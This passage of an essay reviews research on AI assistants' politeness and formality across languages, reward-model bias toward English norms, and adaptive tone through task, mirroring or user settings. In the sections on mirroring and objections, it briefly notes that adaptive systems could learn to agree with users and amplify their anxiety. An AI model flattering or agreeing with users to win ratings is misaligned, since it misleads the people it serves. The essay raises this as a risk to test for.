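Models' politeness differs from people's even in English. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) examines feedback that people and three models, including GPT-4o, wrote on performances such as a talk. The instructions gave the feedback giver's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and sometimes a goal such as being kind or informative. When other people compared the responses, they preferred the models' 66% of the time.

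People used less negative politeness, such as hedging, when their opinion was favourable, but the models kept using it. The models' praise was also more formal, with words such as "excellent" where people wrote "awesome". This doesn't fit the stereotype that models sound like effusive Americans. Hedged praise could lead a listener to think the performance was worse than it was. But raters still liked these replies, so training on their choices would do little to reduce the hedging.

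Directness may carry over from English more than friendliness does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey relying on 2023 research for this point, reports that systems trained mostly on English tend to follow the direct norms of English speakers. The most detailed test of this concerns taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people refuse offers they may want to accept and make offers they may not mean. An Iranian taxi driver might say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. The passenger is expected to insist on paying, so a grateful "That's very kind, thank you!" would be a mistake.

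*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five models on 450 scenes of this kind. Persian custom called for taarof in about 70% of them. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each reply with the expected behaviour, and had 33 people answer a sample of the scenes.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
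| People from outside Iran | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

When the models broke the custom, their replies were usually still polite. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed the custom. A developer who relied on that classifier would have missed the problem.

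Prompting in Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. These models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. However, the scenes cast the model as an Iranian passenger, employee or guest, so the results don't show whether Iranians want an assistant to practise taarof in its ordinary role. Some might find it tiresome to have software deflect their thanks.

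The language of a conversation also affects the advice models give. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered in each language. In a separate condition they answered in English after an instruction to act as a native speaker of it. The models also had to choose between three general courses of action:

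| Recommended action | English | Another language | English, as a "native speaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect, for example by compromising | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Answering in another language made the models less confrontational, but pretending to be a native speaker mostly didn't. The "native speaker" replies contained more positive and friendly words than the replies in other languages. They were also less concrete and showed less of the attention to the user's feelings and relationships that people seem to experience as empathy.

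Won and Hu say that these patterns are not evidence about how real speakers of the languages give advice. They translated the replies back into English before scoring them. This removes distinctions such as "du" and "Sie", so their formality scores can't show whether a model addressed people properly.

In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested forms of address for Korean car assistants. They told 11 models, six of them developed in Korea, to reply in the hae, haeyo or hapsyo style. The models were generally polite when they were supposed to be, but often confused haeyo with hapsyo. Korean speakers mix these two in ordinary conversation, so the error is milder than using hae by mistake. Confusing them matters more to a carmaker that has chosen one style for its assistant.

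Models seem to carry some English norms, particularly directness, into other settings, although switching the language of the prompt changes their behaviour considerably. None of these studies counted compliments or exclamation marks in German or Japanese replies, so it is unknown whether models also carry over American friendliness.

### How English norms get into training

Some measures of tone work only in English. The HumT score relies on the pronouns "he", "she" and "it", but Japanese and Korean speakers often leave such pronouns out. *Casual as an Anchor* treats contractions as a sign of informality. Applied to French, that rule would make even the most formal legal text seem less formal, because French requires "l'eau", not "la eau".

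PRISM's raters lived all over the world but judged only English. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which used PRISM's data to train its models, cautions that they may not reflect preferences in other languages, such as Spanish in Chile or Hebrew in Israel. A German who rates only English replies, for example, cannot indicate a preference between "du" and "Sie".

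Reward models can also score the same content differently in different languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports low consistency across languages in every reward model tested. One built on Qwen was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while others built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The researchers suspect the languages of the original training data are responsible. The language of the ratings may matter too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a reward model trained on English preferences was affected by length much more than one trained on preferences in several languages.

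English ratings could determine which form of address an assistant uses in German. Suppose, for example, that 95% of the comparisons are in English, and raters choose the casual reply in 60% of them. The other 5% are in German, and raters choose the informal "du" over the formal "Sie" in only 30% of them. A reward model that learns a single preference for casual language would estimate it at 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 30%, or 58.5%. If the penalty weight β is again 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "du" by about 31. A model that used each form half the time before training would then use "du" in 97% of its German replies, even though raters chose "Sie" in 70% of the German comparisons.

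A real reward model could avoid this mistake if its training data included enough German pairs that differ in the form of address.

### What local raters and written rules can repair

Local raters can supply the missing preference, but only if developers show them replies that differ enough to choose between. Models' default replies are often too similar, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). For example, if every German reply uses the informal "du", German raters can't teach the model to use the formal "Sie", no matter how many of them there are.

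Local raters also disagree with one another. Native speakers of Persian gave the expected answer in about four out of five scenes that called for taarof. Even if most Germans preferred "Sie", many others would find it stiff, and the result would be weak evidence of preferences in Austria or Switzerland. Recruiting raters by country is better than applying one worldwide norm, but the resulting national norms can still override minorities within each country.

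Written rules work well for forms that grammar marks. In the LoCar study, language-model judges confused haeyo with hapsyo, as did the models they were judging. Jeong and colleagues added a program that checked the ending of every sentence and rejected any reply with a sentence in the wrong style. The judges then assessed the rest in context. Agreement with human labels rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and by 52 percentage points for GPT-5 mini judging the hapsyo style. A developer could use the same check during training to reject replies in the wrong style.

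Such a rule can enforce a style, but someone still has to decide whether a car should speak to its driver in haeyo or hapsyo, and Korean drivers are the people to ask. The program also works only for Korean, because other languages mark politeness differently. A German version would have to distinguish "Sie" ("you") from "sie" ("she" or "they"), which look the same at the start of a sentence.

Taarof is harder still, because the same courteous sentence can be right in one scene and wrong in another. Training on more Persian text isn't enough to teach it. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian, did slightly worse than the original when taarof was expected. Training Llama 3 on labelled examples of the custom worked better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report improvements of 21.8% with one method and 42.3% with another from only 532 examples, though native speakers had to review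 the scenes first.

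## Fitting the register to the task and the person

If preferences differ between countries and between people in the same country, a developer might let the tone vary with the task, the user's own style or a setting the user chooses, instead of using a single tone for everyone. Each method helps in some cases, but the assistant still needs a default for unclear requests, three-word first messages and people who never open the settings.

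### Choosing the tone by task

Cox and Ooi (2022), in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users’ Self-Disclosure?*, tested whether the right level of formality depends on what a chatbot is asking for. They showed 187 people a screenshot of a conversation with a life insurance chatbot. Each person saw one version, in which the chatbot asked for income, credit score or medical history in either casual or formal language. Cox's thesis, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

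| The chatbot asks for… | Appropriate tone: casual | Appropriate tone: formal | Competence: casual | Competence: formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.60 | 5.69 | 5.40 | 5.55 |
| Credit score | 5.53 | 5.23 | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| Medical history | 4.26 | 5.72 | 4.56 | 5.40 |

Only the differences for medical history were statistically significant. Formality didn't change how willing people said they would be to share the information. Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because Americans in an earlier survey also considered credit scores highly sensitive. But with about 31 people per version, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. Some participants did object to casual language about money. One wrote, "Friendly is fine if I'm buying clothes but not when discussing finances."

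The formal chatbot was only moderately formal. One of its conversations scored 50.5 on the F-score, which measures formality by counting parts of speech. A prepared speech scores about the same, while phone conversations score around 36 and informational writing around 61. So the result supports careful wording for medical questions, but not legal prose.

In a second study, 156 people discussed flossing with a scripted chatbot that was either formal or casual. They found both styles equally appropriate and the casual one warmer (5.31 against 4.71), so a rule that chatbots should be formal about health would be too broad. But among the 112 who didn't floss every day, those who had the formal chatbot gave more specific reasons and more workable plans. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but it suggests that the tone people find warmer isn't always the one that helps them with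 the task.

In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) let 327 employees of a large technology company set GPT-4o's tone themselves, using five sliders that they adjusted while chatting with it for each of seven tasks. As mentioned earlier, the average choice fell between informal and moderately formal. Participants particularly valued formality in customer service and coding, and wanted more empathy and sociability for wellbeing and games.

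These are adjustments around a middle level, and a five-point slider may itself encourage people to choose the middle. The chatbots also couldn't solve real problems, so participants judged the tone without needing an answer. During development, GPT-4o still expressed moderate to high empathy towards a sad user when the empathy slider was at its lowest, so the researchers had to make the model check its draft against the settings.

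A developer could automate the choice of register. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four small add-ons for one model, one each to make its replies warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. A separate program, the router, reads each request and selects at most one add-on for warmth and one for length. If no add-on scores highly enough, the unmodified model answers in its default register.

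Other models rated the resulting replies as a better fit for users' preferences than replies from ordinary persona prompts. But the researchers had rewritten each test request to express a preference. Recognising that someone wants a brief answer is easier than working out how to address someone asking about their medical history.

### Mirroring the user

A user who writes "u know why this wont compile" may want a casual reply or may just be in a hurry. The user's style is also no guide to the subject. In Cox and Ooi's screenshots, the customer's messages were identical in every version, but the tone people considered appropriate depended on what the chatbot asked for. A chatbot that only copied the customer's style would have used the same tone to ask about income and medical history.

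Models also vary in how well they match a user's register. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 invented users, each of whom had ten sessions of five messages with each model. Claude also scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including how well they matched the user's formality, emoji and slang. Formality matching averaged 3.42 across five models, the second-lowest of the seven scores, but the range was narrow, from 3.40 for humour to 3.84.

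The models' scores differed more, from 2.45 for Qwen3 to 4.04 for GPT-5. GPT-5's high score fits the earlier suggestion that users who called it too formal meant it was cold. Overall scores rose during the first three sessions and then fell, and no model clearly improved across all ten. Because the users were simulated, we don't know whether real people would have liked the better-matched replies.

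Mirroring can also extend to personality. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and had each person chat with two versions of GPT-4.1, one with the person's own profile and one with the reverse. An outgoing, agreeable person, for example, got one outgoing, agreeable chatbot and one withdrawn, disagreeable one. Sixty-four percent felt closer to the chatbot that resembled them.

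Some participants may simply have liked the more pleasant chatbot. The matching versions sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable people showed the strongest preference for a match. The experiment also had no version with an ordinary default tone, so it can't show that mirroring is better than a good default.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found little benefit from matching a model's personality to the user's. They had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5, which argued for or against it. Introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and less competent. Matching people's opinions had a much stronger effect, making the model seem more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. A system that adapts to whatever each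 user rates highly could therefore learn to agree with users before it learns much about which tone they prefer.

Earlier research is mixed too. *Vibe Check* (2025) cites studies in which people preferred a personality that matched their own, one in which they tended to prefer a complementary one, and one in which matching a health assistant to the user had no significant benefit.

Matching a user's mood can be harmful. In another experiment by Castiello and colleagues, 89 people talked to an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. They felt closer to the calm version on average, but the more anxious they were, the closer they tended to feel to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30). Participants also wrote more negative messages to the anxious version. UX Magazine points out that a system designed to build rapport could match a user's anxiety, receive more anxious messages and match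 those too. The chats were too short to test this, but the risk is a good reason not to copy distress. The magazine recommends giving users control of the tone instead of silently mirroring them, and discloses that OneReach.ai partly funded the research.

### Letting users set the tone

ChatGPT already lets users choose a "base style and tone", such as Professional or Friendly. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes four more controls that OpenAI added in December 2025, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users can set each to more, less or default. They can also write custom instructions about tone and level of detail, as OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) explains. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reports that the controls took effect at once and could make ChatGPT sound like anything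 from a human resources department to an overdramatic friend.

According to OpenAI's help page, the chosen base style applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. Instructions during a conversation can change it, and a saved memory can weaken it, for example if the user once asked for serious replies. None of the four newer controls adjusts formality, so someone who wants kind but formal replies would have to try combining the Professional style with more warmth. Because the same style applies to every chat, it reflects the user's preference but doesn't adjust to the task.

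Being able to choose a persona may have some value in itself. Nißen (2022) tested chatbot personas that ranged from a distant institution to a peer, and people thought better of the peer when they could choose their persona freely. Participants under 40 bonded more with the distant personas and older participants with the closer ones, so giving younger users a chummy assistant by default would have been a mistake.

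### What people ask for and what they reward

Settings assume that people can describe what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this with PRISM's ratings. Before scoring 29,347 replies, 1,396 participants had rated how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. The researchers paired each attribute with a feature they could measure in the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. They then estimated

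effect of the feature on a rating = β + γ × stated importance

Here β is the feature's effect for someone with average priorities, and γ is how much that effect grows with each standard deviation of stated importance. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be clearly positive. It averaged 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, though the survey hadn't asked about length.

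Despite this result, people may still know what they value. Participants who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. Many of the measured features were poor proxies for the attributes. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found a reply.

Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. But even these requests hardly helped to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A model based on everyone's ratings got 65.8% of pairs right, and Chen and colleagues tried to improve it:

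| What they added or changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, linked to others' views of each model | +0.02 |
| The person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal data | +1.11 |

The 0.13 points amount to one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the better general model.

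People differ in how much they prefer longer replies. On a standardised scale, the average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies when everything else is equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to identify them. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02.

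*PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalisation by having participants from the original study compare several models, including one fine-tuned on their own past preferences and one fine-tuned on everyone's. Chen and colleagues describe the gain from individual preferences as marginal.

### Designing a better settings page

None of the seven attributes was warmth or formality, and the replies came from 2023 models, so these results apply to tone settings only by analogy. They suggest asking users about things they can see in a reply, such as emoji, headers and lists, which ChatGPT has controls for. "Warm" is vaguer, because it could mean sympathy, patience, compliments or exclamation marks. A user who wants patience and selects more warmth might get compliments like "Great question!" instead.

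A page could instead show two replies to the same message and ask which the user prefers, or offer separate switches for compliments, contractions and acknowledging feelings. It should also cover length, which had the largest effect on ratings in the study. ChatGPT's four newer controls don't include length, so users have to specify it in their instructions. The best time to ask may be just after a reply, when the user has something specific to react to.

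Someone who turns emoji off should get fewer emoji, whether or not that choice helps a model predict their ratings, so the tiny gain in prediction isn't an argument against settings.

### Remembering preferences

An assistant could learn a user's preferences from corrections, but current systems aren't good at it. *Why Bother Me Again?* tested four memory systems with four simulated users, each over 99 sessions representing four months. The users had preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, including tone and emotional engagement. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and aspect, the user had different preferences for work and private life.

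Systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better than systems with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Even when the right preference was available, models often reverted to their default behavior.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people chose a personalised reply over an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons, but the system had fitted those replies to invented personas that the participants knew nothing about. This makes the result hard to interpret. The personalised replies may have been better for most people, for example because they asked before taking action.

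### Objections to adaptive tone

If Komando is right that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone controls, settings can't replace a good default.

The people most at risk of dependence may also choose the warmest setting, though none of these studies tracked who uses the controls. Removing the choice would also take it from everyone who simply likes a friendly tone. A safer design would let the setting change the wording but not add claims of friendship, pleas to stay or unearned agreement.

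Developers would then have to check that the design works. ChatGPT's four newer controls have three positions each, giving 81 combinations per base style. Testing them all thoroughly would be expensive, but a developer could at least test the warmest and most enthusiastic combination for accuracy and sycophancy. Those tests should include messages from sad users, because warmth training raised error rates more when users expressed sadness.

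Guessing users' moods could make an assistant seem intrusive, even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose 2% of messages come from upset users, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 1.8% of all messages and wrongly flag 4.9%, so 73% of the sympathetic replies it triggered would go to people who weren't upset. It is safer to acknowledge what users say about their circumstances than to infer feelings from short sentences or missing punctuation.

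### One conversation, two changes of subject

Suppose a user writes, "script drops the last row of my csv, why". The assistant can answer plainly:

> The slice `df[:-1]` leaves out the last row. Use `df` on its own.

The user replies, "thanks. my mum died this morning, need to finish this before i fly home". Now the assistant should respond to the news, but the user has also said what they need:

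> That's awful news, and you're still trying to finish this before a flight. What's left to do? I can help you get through it quickly, or write a short note asking a colleague to take over.

This reply doesn't claim to share the grief, guess at other feelings or tell the user to take a breath. Its formality has barely changed from the first reply, but it is much warmer. Any of the three methods could get this moment wrong if the developer relied on it alone:

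| Method | After news of the death | Back to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tone by task | Stays plain unless the system notices the new subject | Plain, perhaps abruptly so |
| Mirroring the user's style | Clipped and lower-case, because the user's style hasn't changed | Clipped and lower-case |
| A "more enthusiastic" setting | Upbeat, unless the model overrides the setting | Upbeat |

The user then writes, "just the dates, they sort wrong". They have chosen to return to the work, so the assistant can do the same without repeating its condolences:

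> The dates are text, so they sort by their first digits. You can convert them to dates by adding this line above the sort: `df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], dayfirst=True)`. It assumes they're written day first, like 31/12/2026.

The reply includes a complete line to paste and the assumption behind it, because someone in this position may not have the energy to check the answer. It is as plain as the first reply, but a joke would be out of place here.

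If the assistant saves a note that the user is grieving and prefers a gentle tone, it might open its answer to a spreadsheet question next month with sympathy. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes the same mistake in file-based memory, which applied a preference outside the situation it came from. The assistant shouldn't save such a note unless the user asks it to.
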